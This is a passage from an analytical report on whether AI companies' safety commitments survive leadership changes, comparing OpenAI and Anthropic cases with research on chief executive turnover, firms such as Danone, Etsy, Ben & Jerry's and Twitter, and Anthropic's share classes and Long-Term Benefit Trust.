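Anthropic made the largest change to a written promise in the same month, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to limit its own risks regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on much the same reasoning. Both companies had made a promise when they expected others to be careful, then decided it had become too burdensome to keep alone. This is the problem of time inconsistency, and here it arose without a change of leader.

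Anthropic lost a senior safety researcher that month too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, resigned on 9 February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving, so it is unclear whether he left because of the new policy. His exit shows that safety staff also leave companies whose founders are firmly in control.

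Anthropic's pause on releases in November 2026 was stricter than the new text of its safety commitments required. OpenAI, by contrast, apparently failed to deliver on its generous Superalignment promise, which stayed online.

### The cases compared

The table judges the main cases on the four counts, after about a year where enough time has passed.

| Case | Text | Money and staff | Enforcement | Conduct |
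|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removes and reinstates Altman, November 2023 | Earlier promises stood, and OpenAI added a framework | Two safety teams closed | Most old directors left; new safety committee | Computing pledge reportedly unmet |
| Superalignment's leaders leave OpenAI, May 2024 | Pledge still online | Team closed | No outside check | Pledge reportedly never met |
| OpenAI moves its head of Preparedness, July 2024 | Looser framework in April 2025 | Several teams shared the work | Internal panel took over governance | No safety report for GPT-4.1 |
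| Heidecke leaves OpenAI, July 2026 (five months on) | Rewrite under way | No known job losses, but no single team | Safety reports to a research executive; new expert on board committee | OpenAI paused Astra, but was slow to act on an alarm |
| OpenAI revises its framework, April 2025, Altman stays | Testing promise dropped; clause about rivals added | Mission alignment team closed | Chief executive still decided, with the panel's advice | Watchdog alleged a breach of Californian law; OpenAI disputed it |
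| Anthropic rewrites its policy, February 2026, Amodei stays (nine months on) | Promise to act alone dropped | Head of safeguards research left | Board approves changes after consulting the trust | Paused general release of new advanced models |

The rows are not independent. Five of the six concern OpenAI, and the four that began between November 2023 and April 2025 overlap in time, so a single event, such as the closure of the Superalignment team, counts against more than one row.

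### Did the changes of leader do the damage?

The table cannot isolate the effect of replacing a chief executive, because none of its rows includes a new chief executive who stayed. Altman, who made OpenAI's early promises, came back to run the company, and the lasting change in November 2023 was to the board.

Two smaller companies, Inflection and Stability AI, lost their chief executives in 2024. Both had signed the White House commitments, but a new chief executive could stop following them without announcing it, so outsiders would not know when the change happened.

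Even several clean cases wouldn't settle the question. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a stable leader weakens an important promise in one year out of three, and that a change of leader doubles the risk. About four out of six changes of leader would then be followed by a weakened promise within a year. But if changes of leader had no effect, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing four or more. Bolhuis and colleagues needed 132 changes of governor to find their pattern, and only 18 of those accounted for most of the result.

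The examples of companies with stable leaders are also a biased sample. This report includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because each weakened a promise and journalists noticed. A company that kept its promises for the same three years would not have made the news. These cases show that companies sometimes weaken promises without a change of leader, but not how often, and without that rate nobody can tell how much a change of leader raises the risk.

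Safety staff don't leave at random either. Leike and Robinson both said they left because of how OpenAI was already behaving. Anyone who counted safety exits and then looked for broken promises would therefore find plenty, even if no exit caused one. Economists faced the same problem when studying central bank governors, because high inflation helps get them dismissed.

A faster race between companies could also cause both the reorganisation and any weaker testing that followed it. Chen gave shorter release cycles as the reason for moving safety into research, and shorter cycles would leave less time for testing no matter who ran the safety teams. In that case, it would be a mistake to blame any weaker testing on Heidecke's departure.

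The public also hears more from people who leave in protest than from people who leave satisfied, or who stay and think the company is doing well. The protesters' accounts are still valuable, because they saw things outsiders can't, and several of them agree about the pressure to release quickly. But these accounts are a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI has had the most public departures of any company discussed here, but it had the highest score in the study of the White House commitments. That study covered only disclosed conduct, so it would have missed a team that never got the computing power it was promised.

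The evidence that safety commitments weaken under the same leader is stronger than the evidence that turnover weakens them. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their frameworks under the chief executives who had introduced them, and both cited their rivals as a reason. Turnover among safety staff probably adds to the harm, mainly by removing people who know what the company promised and are willing to argue about it. The most worrying case is still November 2023, when OpenAI's board used its strongest power by firing the chief executive, but he returned to the job.

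A better test would score the same companies on the same promises every year and record each change of chief executive, controlling owner or safety chief, along with the reason for it. Researchers could start from the sixteen-company study. If they repeated it before and after a handover, they could compare the change in that company's score with the change at companies whose leaders stayed, as Bolhuis and colleagues did with inflation.

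## What happens to a company's social promises when its founder or chief executive leaves?

Most of the people who wrote the AI companies' promises still run those companies, but ordinary companies change chief executives often. Like AI companies, they also have private owners and competitors, which central banks lack. As at central banks, business policy changes little after a planned retirement, and more when a board may have wanted the old leader out. Whether a social promise survives seems to depend a good deal on who besides the departing leader can defend it.

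### How much does the person at the top matter?

A company that cuts its research budget under a new boss may do so because of the boss, or because its whole industry is in trouble. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tried to separate the two by following about 500 senior managers who each worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999. If companies tend to borrow more while a particular manager is there, the habit probably belongs to the manager. They treated each policy, such as borrowing or research spending, as a sum:

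policy = year effect + company effect + current conditions + manager effect + unexplained remainder

The company effect covers whatever is permanently different about a company. The method works only for managers who change companies, because it can't separate the effect of a manager who spends a whole career at one company from the effect of the company.

Adding manager effects to the model raised the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average. The gain was about 11 points for the number of acquisitions but only two for borrowing. Managers also took their habits to their next company. If a manager's first company had borrowed 1% more than the model predicted, the second typically borrowed about 0.5% more than predicted.

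However, boards choose whom to hire, and a board that has already decided to expand may look for someone known for buying companies. Bertrand and Schoar checked the timing by repeating their analysis as if each manager had joined the second company three years earlier. They found almost no change in policy over those years, so the changes began once the manager arrived. But a board may have wanted the change and waited for the right person to carry it out, and Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured managers' causal effect on policy.

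### When the board did not plan the change

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, looked at chief executives who left for reasons unconnected with company policy, such as death, illness or retirement at a normal age. Those companies' policies varied no more than usual afterwards. An earlier version, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), used data on 8,615 companies and found no significant unusual change in growth, investment, borrowing or profitability.

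Fee and colleagues did find unusually large policy changes after other departures, which a board may have forced. The changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. This suggests that new chief executives do change companies, but largely in ways the board expected when it picked them.

The two studies' findings differ partly because they cover different events. Bertrand and Schoar followed people companies had hired from outside, often, presumably, to do something new. Many of the successions in the later study came when the board had no particular wish for change and could look for someone similar to the departing leader.

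Part of the disagreement may also be statistical. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis in *Revisiting managerial “style”* and generally got weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers to companies where they had never worked, and the estimated effects were generally as strong as with the real data. A model with hundreds of manager effects can easily fit random variation. This is a serious problem for the original estimates, but it doesn't explain why Fee and colleagues found large changes after some departures and not others.

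An average can also hide large effects in both directions. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023) studied 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Share prices fell by about 1% on average over four days, too little to distinguish from zero. But in a tenth of cases they fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Investors were often right. Over the next three years, the third of companies with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than similar companies, and the third with the best reactions 5.7 points less often.

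Jenter and colleagues found no unusual changes in performance when the chief executive had been ill before dying, perhaps because the company had time to prepare. Fee and colleagues grouped sudden deaths with slower ones, which may have hidden the effect of losing a leader without warning.

Founders mattered more than other chief executives. Share prices fell by 5.9% on average after the sudden death of a founder in the youngest third of chief executives (under 59), and rose by 7.0% after the death of one in the oldest third (over 65). Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg would all be in the youngest group. But share prices reflect only what investors expect to earn, so they might rise because investors expect the successor to drop an expensive promise.

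### Social policy and the chief executive

A chief executive has more direct control over voluntary social policy than over profit, which also depends on luck. In *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) estimated that chief executives accounted for about 30% of the variation in outside ratings of how American companies treated their employees, communities and the environment, among other things. The figure was 27% in a sample of successions that followed a death, illness or normal retirement. So social policy, unlike the financial policies that Fee and colleagues studied, may change with the leader even when the board did not plan the change.

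The estimate depends heavily on the method, though. Suppose a company's rating is 5 under its first chief executive, 10 under the second and 12 under the third. Compared with the company's average of 9, the second contributed 1 point. Compared with the first chief executive, the same person contributed 5. Wernicke and colleagues preferred to compare each leader with the one before, but they also tried other methods on the same ratings:

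| Method | Variation explained by chief executives |
|---|---|
| Follow only those who led two companies, as Bertrand and Schoar did | 6.8% |
| Compare each with the company's average | 12.7% |
| Follow those who led two companies, and include other leaders of the same companies | 15.3% |
| Estimate year, industry, company and leader effects together | 22.3% |
| Compare each with the company just before they took over | 29.8% |

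The samples also differ, and the lowest figure comes from only 48 people. That figure is probably too low, since it counts only habits a person showed at two companies. The highest is probably too high, because it includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company in the same years, such as a merger. Even by that method, the company's condition before the new leader arrived explained 34%, more than the leader did.

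These percentages don't show whether promises get weaker or stronger. Chulkov (2025) found that, among more than 2,000 American companies, managers discussed climate change less on calls with investors in the year after a chief executive left, but found no such link before the departure. What managers say is only a rough guide to what companies do, but *Outside CEOs’ Hesitancy Toward Environmental Responsibility* (2025), which covers heavily polluting companies in China, also warns that chief executives hired from outside can weaken a company's environmental record.

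This research doesn't compare promises by how well they were protected. Individual companies are a better guide to whether protection matters, although four cases can show only how a protection works or fails, not how often.

### Danone: a purpose written into the statutes

In June 2020 the French food company Danone became the first listed company to adopt a new legal status, *société à mission* (mission-driven company). Under its chair and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, it added a purpose, "bringing health through food to as many people as possible", and four social and environmental objectives to its articles of association. Shareholders approved this with 99% of the vote, according to OneStop ESG's *How Danone Is Rebuilding Food Sustainability Around Health, Farmers and Nature*.

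Nine months later the board removed Faber. The Star's *Danone board ousts Faber as chairman after activist pressure* (2021) reported that several shareholders had pressed for his removal, including the investment funds Artisan Partners and Bluebell Capital. According to a Columbia Business School case summary, activists said his social priorities had hurt returns, while others blamed market conditions. Pioneers Post's *How ousted boss Emmanuel Faber future-proofed Danone’s mission* (2021) predicted that the legal status would make it hard for new executives to change course.

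Although the status did not protect Faber, it bound his successors. Segrestin, Levillain and Hatchuel (2025) explain how in *Incorporating Purpose*. Changing the purpose takes two-thirds of shareholders' votes. A mission committee, separate from the board and including at least one employee, can obtain any document it needs and reports every year. An outside auditor checks the company at least every two years. If the auditor finds that the company has missed an objective, anyone can go to court to stop it calling itself mission-driven. Shareholders can also sue a chief executive whose decisions clearly contradict the purpose.

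The two-thirds rule protects well against a small activist fund but not against a determined buyer. Danone reports that holders of 73% of its shares took part in the 2026 shareholders' meeting. At that turnout, and with one vote per share, owners of about 49% of the company could delete the purpose, and owners of just over 24% could block them.

Levillain, Hatchuel and colleagues concluded in *The emergence of multipolar corporate governance* that the mission committee kept Danone committed to its purpose through the crisis and acted as a check on the board. They relied on interviews with committee members and managers, including Faber, who had reasons to think well of the arrangement. Two of the researchers had also helped develop the ideas behind the French law.

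Danone had finished renewing its board by 2023, yet in 2026 it told shareholders that its three social and environmental priorities were unchanged. OneStop ESG says that the committee's April 2026 report found most of the first set of objectives met or exceeded. But Danone chooses the committee's members and sets its own targets. Its purpose is also broad enough that a company selling yogurt and bottled water can pursue it without giving up much profit. A promise to hold back a profitable AI model would be harder to keep. Danone also traces its social commitments to 1972, so they might have survived without the new status.

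### Etsy: a certificate that the company could give up

In 2012, Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, earned B Corp status, a private certification for companies that score well enough on an assessment of their social and environmental conduct. In May 2017, under pressure from investors over costs and slow growth, Etsy's board replaced its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman. The company cut about a fifth of its staff that year.

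To keep the certificate, Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation. Silverman decided against it, and the company gave up the certificate at the end of 2017. No outsider could make Etsy keep it, because it was voluntary. Becoming a public benefit corporation would have been harder to reverse, but Silverman's predecessor, Dickerson, had not made that change either, although he had run Etsy for two years after it went public.

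The legal change might not have achieved much. Segrestin and colleagues point out that the usual American benefit corporation is governed like any other company and reports on itself without an outside audit. Some of Etsy's environmental work also continued without the label. In 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries. This probably appealed to its customers, and new leaders have little reason to drop a promise that helps sales.

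### Ben & Jerry's: a contract that outlived the sale

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board with primary responsibility for the brand's social mission. Most of its members could choose their own successors. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.

This gave the board the right to go to court, which Etsy's staff and customers lacked. It sued in 2022, after Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company, undoing the board's decision to stop sales in Israeli settlements. A judge refused to block the transfer, and the two sides settled. The board sued again in 2024, saying Unilever had stopped it from speaking about Gaza, and in 2025 it accused Unilever of removing the brand's chief executive for supporting the social mission. Unilever rejected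 the board's claims. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, resigned in September 2025 and said the brand had lost its independence.

In December 2025 Unilever split off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which inherited the agreement. The new owner had already said that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer met the criteria to serve. Magnum then set a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which ruled out Mittal and other long-serving members. The limit removed some of the owner's main critics, although term limits are common and often sensible.

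The contract lasted 25 years and survived a second change of owner, so it was far stronger than a company policy. Its weakness was that the owner controlled the money and the choice of chief executive, and eventually gained influence over who sat on the board. Governments have influenced central banks in a similar way, by choosing the governor when the law prevents them from dismissing one.

### Twitter: nothing to stop a new owner

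Twitter had written rules on abuse and misinformation, staff to enforce them and an outside advisory council, but its owner could end all of these at will. Elon Musk agreed to buy the company in April 2022 and made clear that he wanted looser moderation. When he tried to withdraw, Twitter's directors sued to make him complete the purchase because he had offered shareholders a high price, even though the directors were formally in charge of the policies he opposed.

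Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022, dismissed the chief executive and the head of legal and policy the same day, and laid off about half the staff a week later. In November the company stopped enforcing its policy on false claims about COVID-19, and in December it dissolved its trust and safety advisory council. Australia's online safety regulator later reported that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide, including about 80% of the engineers in that group. Most of the written rules against abuse stayed in place.

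Segrestin and colleagues argue that ordinary company law leaves any social aim exposed in this way, since shareholders can drop it if they change their minds or sell. Musk's case is extreme because he became both owner and chief executive and had said beforehand what he disliked, but the same law applies to a buyer who has stated no objections.

### Companies that a foundation owns

A founder can prevent such a sale by giving the shares to a foundation. When the German lens maker Carl Zeiss died in 1888, his heirs and his partner, the scientist Ernst Abbe, had very different plans for the company. Abbe bought the heirs out and transferred the company to a foundation. The foundation's 1896 constitution allowed investments only if they served the company's learning and long-term health, regardless of profit. Foundations are also the main owners of Bosch and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

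The best evidence comes from Denmark, where such industrial foundations are common. Steen Thomsen and his co-authors found in 2018 that foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other Danish companies, borrowed less and survived longer.

However, foundation-owned companies are a select group. A founder has to be willing to give away a fortune, and the company probably has to be sound enough to manage without much outside money. Suppose that sturdy companies have an 80% chance of lasting 20 years and fragile ones have a 40% chance. If three-quarters of foundation-owned companies are sturdy but only half of other companies are, 70% of foundation-owned companies will last 20 years, compared with 60% of the others, even if foundation ownership makes no difference.

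A company can also survive without keeping its promises, and low turnover among managers may mean that nobody removes them even when they do badly. But a foundation can act forcefully, as in 2025, when the Novo Nordisk Foundation pushed out Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors in a dispute over how fast to change the board as sales slowed. So a promise under foundation ownership depends on who runs the foundation and what they care about.

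Patagonia, an American clothing company, tried something similar in 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, put all the voting shares, 2% of the total, into a trust that must protect the company's environmental mission. Another body holds the remaining shares and spends the dividends on environmental causes. Segrestin and colleagues note that the family still appoints and controls the board, so the arrangement will face a harder test when the family no longer has that control.

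Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation have some of the same powers over directors, but neither owns most of its company. Full foundation ownership would be difficult for an AI company, because AI companies need to raise a lot of money and a foundation that wants to keep control can't easily let its company sell new shares.

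## What would happen at Anthropic if its founders left?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one share of the company, which lets it choose most of the directors. Since the directors appoint the chief executive, the trust would have a strong indirect say in who succeeded Dario Amodei. The founders also have a special share, which gives them a narrow majority in most other shareholder votes. They would keep it if one of them left, but it lapses when too few remain.

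### Five classes of share

Most companies give every share one vote and an equal claim on profits. Anthropic separated votes from profits when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of share. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published on 19 November, the day trading began, reports that the trust chooses four of the seven directors.

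| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | None |
| F (one share) | A holding company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees, except the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% in total while Class F exists | Yes |
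| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

If every Class A shareholder opposed the founders on a general matter, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Issuing more Class A shares would not change this, and neither would the founders giving away most of theirs. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holding. The seven would then own about 2% of Anthropic and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

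The seven founders with a part in the holding company are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann, whom Anthropic also calls a co-founder, has no part in it, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

Amazon and Google, which have invested in Anthropic, hold Class N shares, so they can't vote on how it is run. If either company sells these shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert to Class A shares, which carry votes.

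### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although Anthropic's founders helped choose the first group. Trustees can't own a stake in the company.

In late October 2026, one seat was empty. The chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and once helped to manage GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The other members were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on security; and Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026 and had chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014.

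Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which would be a warning sign for a central bank governor. Short terms do the most harm when the person under supervision decides who is reappointed, and at Anthropic the other trustees decide. But three trustees who agree could replace the remaining two within a year, without approval from anyone outside the trust.

Trustees have sometimes left quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but he was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October.

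Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the prospectus. They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice.

Anthropic must also warn the trustees before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong about the charter in force before the listing, gives the examples of handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. An earlier version of the charter required five calendar days' warning before a transfer of half the voting power. That gives the trustees time to call their directors, but hardly enough to investigate for themselves. If a safety team slowly lost staff, that would not obviously trigger a warning, so the trustees would have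 to hear about it from directors or managers.

### If Dario Amodei resigned

The board would choose his successor, and the trust's four directors could decide alone if they agreed. The three directors the founders elect would need the support of at least one of those four.

This majority exists only when the trust fills its seats. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three trust directors on a board of six: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Votes could therefore tie. Under the charter that loops examined, the chief executive breaks a tie if they are a director and have no conflict of interest. A single vacancy could thus give the deciding vote to the chief executive, whom the trust's directors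 are supposed to supervise.

If Dario Amodei left the board as well, the trust's three directors would outnumber the other two until the founders used their Class F share to fill his seat. They could give it to the new chief executive or to one of themselves. The remaining founders would also have plenty of informal influence on the choice. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that she also sits on the nominating and governance committee. Stock exchange rules would normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most board seats.

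The new chief executive could not rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy alone, because the board must approve changes. The trust's four directors, voting together, could pass or block a change even if all three of the founders' directors disagreed.

Decisions that the policy leaves open are less well protected. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board could always step in, because it can dismiss the chief executive, but it would have to learn of the problem in time and be willing to act. If a successor ended the November 2026 pause on general releases, for example, the directors would have to decide whether the issue was important enough to confront the successor.

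Amodei might keep some of his power after resigning as chief executive. A founder's say over the Class F share depends on belonging to the holding company, and resigning may not end that membership. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the arrangement would last as long as three of the seven founders kept a minimum number of shares. If membership also depends on keeping shares, Amodei could retire and still help elect three directors, much as Larry Page and Sergey Brin kept control of Alphabet after they stopped running it.

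### If the founders disagreed

The founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share. While all seven take part, four votes are enough to decide, and a yes-or-no question can't end in a tie unless somebody abstains. If one founder leaves the holding company, the other six could tie three to three. An election with several candidates could also leave nobody with a majority.

If most of the founders can't agree, Anthropic divides the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders decide the outcome. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes support a candidate for the board and 40% oppose, the founders' 50.1% also splits 60 to 40, and the candidate gets 60% of the total.

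The founders could still vote their own Class A shares. These make up at least a tenth of the class, and probably more, because part of the company is held as Class N shares, which have no votes. The founders' votes could easily decide a close election, but if it weren't close, investors such as pension funds and asset managers would choose three of Anthropic's seven directors.

If the founders split, the trust would still elect four directors, and the board would still appoint the chief executive and approve changes to the safety framework. The trust's directors might gain influence, because the other three would no longer represent a united group of founders.

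A sale of the company would be more worrying. A merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. A united group of founders can block one in the shareholder vote, but if the founders were divided and investors liked the price, only the board could stop it. Twitter's directors showed in 2022 how hard it can be to resist a high offer. Anthropic's directors have better legal grounds to refuse one, because the company is a public benefit corporation, and the trust could replace four of them if they seemed ready to sell to a careless buyer.

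Control also becomes more concentrated as founders leave. Once only three remain in the holding company, any two would decide how to cast 50.1% of the general vote. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the three, the siblings could control most shareholder decisions at a company that Reuters expected the stock market to value at $1.5 trillion.

### If too few founders remained

The Class F share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the holding company. This may happen long after they stop working at Anthropic. If shareholding is all that counts, the founders could all retire and still keep their majority for decades.

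Dina reports that the filing also allows the founders to name successors in a confidential, ranked list. In Lichtenberg's account, only the seven founders count towards the minimum of three, which suggests that a successor could not keep the share in force. If successors did count, the share could outlast all seven founders, and investors would not know in advance who would control half the votes.

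Once the share was gone, Class A shareholders would decide general matters and elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose. The trust would keep its four directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the trust "will run Anthropic once enough founders leave". It would do so indirectly. Its directors could appoint the chief executive and approve or block a new safety framework on their own, but the trustees still could not order a manager to delay a model.

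Anthropic has prepared for outsiders who might try to take over once the Class F share disappears. The board then divides into three groups of similar size (on a board of seven, two groups of two and one of three), and each group serves for three years. Because the groups' terms end at different times, as at the Federal Reserve, winning a majority takes longer.

The three-year terms add only a little protection while the trust keeps its share, because a hostile buyer who owned every Class A share could still elect no more than three directors. The terms would matter much more if the trust lost its share too. Shareholders would then presumably elect all seven directors, and a buyer would need at least two annual elections to win four seats, instead of the one it would need if the whole board were elected every year.

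Three-year terms also protect directors who perform badly. Most large American companies have dropped these terms this century, partly because they make a board slower to respond to its shareholders. Anthropic's founders seem to have decided that a slow board is safer than one a buyer can quickly take control of. That choice is reasonable only while the directors care about safety.

### Who can overrule the trust

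In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyer John Morley and his co-authors called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Neither statement specified how large the majority had to be, and critics worried that a few large investors might be able to abolish the trust whenever they disliked its actions.

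The 85% figure comes from the charter that Anthropic used before the listing. One way to amend the parts about the trust required 75% of the voting power until November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, and 85% after that, according to a separate Longterm Wiki entry. The threshold rose a year after the last stage in the trust's gradual gain of board seats. A second way to amend them relied on a large majority of the founders' own shares.

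Under an earlier version of the charter, shareholders also needed three-quarters of the board to approve such an amendment. On a board of seven, that means six directors, so at least three of the four chosen by the trust would have had to vote to weaken it.

Loops examined Anthropic's charter, as amended in September 2026, and found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one, but only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several other share classes. Loops presumed that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic had not published.

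The listing then changed who has votes. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This power can't come from the old 85% rule. If that rule still applied to the general vote, the founders, with 50.1% of the vote, would need another 34.9%, or about 70% of all Class A votes. They would have to persuade public investors, and the employees' Class E shares would not help because they carry no general votes.

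The employees' shares make sense as part of an override. The prospectus restricts them to "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. The Information had reported in September that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some issues. Stokel-Walker wrote on the day of the listing that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement among several parties.

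So the 85% figure is out of date, and Mowshowitz's reading is the better guide to the listed company. The founders can't remove the trust's powers without the employees, who vote separately, and public investors can't remove them without the founders while the founders hold the Class F share. This is close to Lohmann's costly override for central banks, because asking thousands of employees to vote against the company's own safety trustees would be hard to do quietly.

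This protection depends on whose side the employees take. About 95% of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman against the board in November 2023, and a vote like that would pass almost any threshold. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than OpenAI's did, and many joined for that reason. But they also own shares, and a trust that held back a profitable model would cost them money. The trust is most needed when popular founders want to release something that the trust's directors want to stop, but that is also when the override is most likely to succeed.

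The employees may also protect the trust better than the old rule did. That rule required only a percentage of votes, so rich investors could buy enough shares to reach the threshold, but nobody can buy Class E shares on the stock market. Once the founders' share lapses, the founders can no longer supply their part of the override, so the trust should be harder to remove than it is now.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the prospectus. Even if the Class T share passed to someone with no duty to Anthropic's mission, directors would still have to follow the parts of the charter about its public benefit purpose. That is a weaker safeguard than a trust that supports the mission, since directors have wide discretion over how to pursue that purpose.

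### The case for the trust

In most public benefit corporations, ordinary shareholders can still elect directors who put profit ahead of safety. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley et al., Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as Anthropic's main innovation because it addresses this problem. Under the trust, people who gain nothing when the share price rises elect most of the board.

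Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted directors to have both the accountability and the incentives to balance profit against the public interest when a decision could affect people far outside the company. If investors choose the board, a director who votes to delay a model might lose the next election. At Anthropic, the trust can re-elect that director, and neither the founders nor the investors can prevent it by an ordinary vote.

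Another advantage of the design is that the trust belongs to no single founder and doesn't have to be rebuilt when one leaves. If a safety-minded chief executive left, the trustees could choose directors who would look for a similar successor.

The power to overrule the trust is also part of the case for it. Five trustees who choose their own successors could become careless or pursue their own aims, and without an override nobody could remove them, which economists would call entrenchment. The trust agreement also lets the company, and shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, enforce its terms. This may be only an ordinary legal remedy for when trustees break their own rules, though critics first suspected that it gave investors a hidden way to control the trustees.

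### Would the trustees act?

Frazier called Anthropic's structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A trust can have every legal power it needs and still approve whatever management proposes.

Some of the rules have been hard to check. When loops wrote in early October, Anthropic had published neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that the trust appears to have signed, which might limit whom the trust can appoint as a director. Loops thought Anthropic might publish both as part of the listing, and argued that the public has an interest in knowing who governs such capable models. Secrecy makes an override easier, because outsiders can't protest the breach of a rule they have never seen.

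Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. The October list supports him, since the four trustees know about global health, national security, economics and physics, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024. Anthropic's board has a committee on safety and risk, but its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, who come from medicine and government.

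The trustees' main job is to judge people, so general experience isn't necessarily a weakness. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions under political pressure, which an expert on neural networks may not have done. But if no trustee or director can judge the evidence when managers say a model is safe, the board will have to rely on the managers or hire outside experts. Such a board would challenge a new chief executive less than Amodei's own researchers might expect.

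The trust's record on appointments is also mixed. Kreps's seat was empty for months, and the trust was also slow to replace trustees who left in its early years. A body that takes so long over its main task may not move quickly in an emergency. But the trust has attracted prominent people whose careers don't depend on Anthropic, which makes them freer to disagree with the company's founders.

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, doubts that any of these structures matters much. She compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that, despite their quite different legal forms, all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest because AI is so expensive to build. Anthropic does face financial pressure, with an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

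Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced eleven days after the listing, counts against the strongest version of her claim. It also shows how little a prospectus can reveal about how a company will act. In October, Mowshowitz had taken the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. But Amodei announced the pause himself, so it is better evidence about him than about the trust.

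No dispute between the trust and the founders has become public. The trustees may have won arguments in private, or may never have started one. Anthropic's yearly public benefit report ends with a commentary from the trust, where the trustees could state a disagreement (Anthropic, 2026). They could also replace a director. Until they do either against the wishes of Anthropic's leaders, outsiders have very little evidence that the trust is independent in practice, although they have good evidence that it is legally independent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* makes the same point with the example of OpenAI.

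## What would bind the next leader at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

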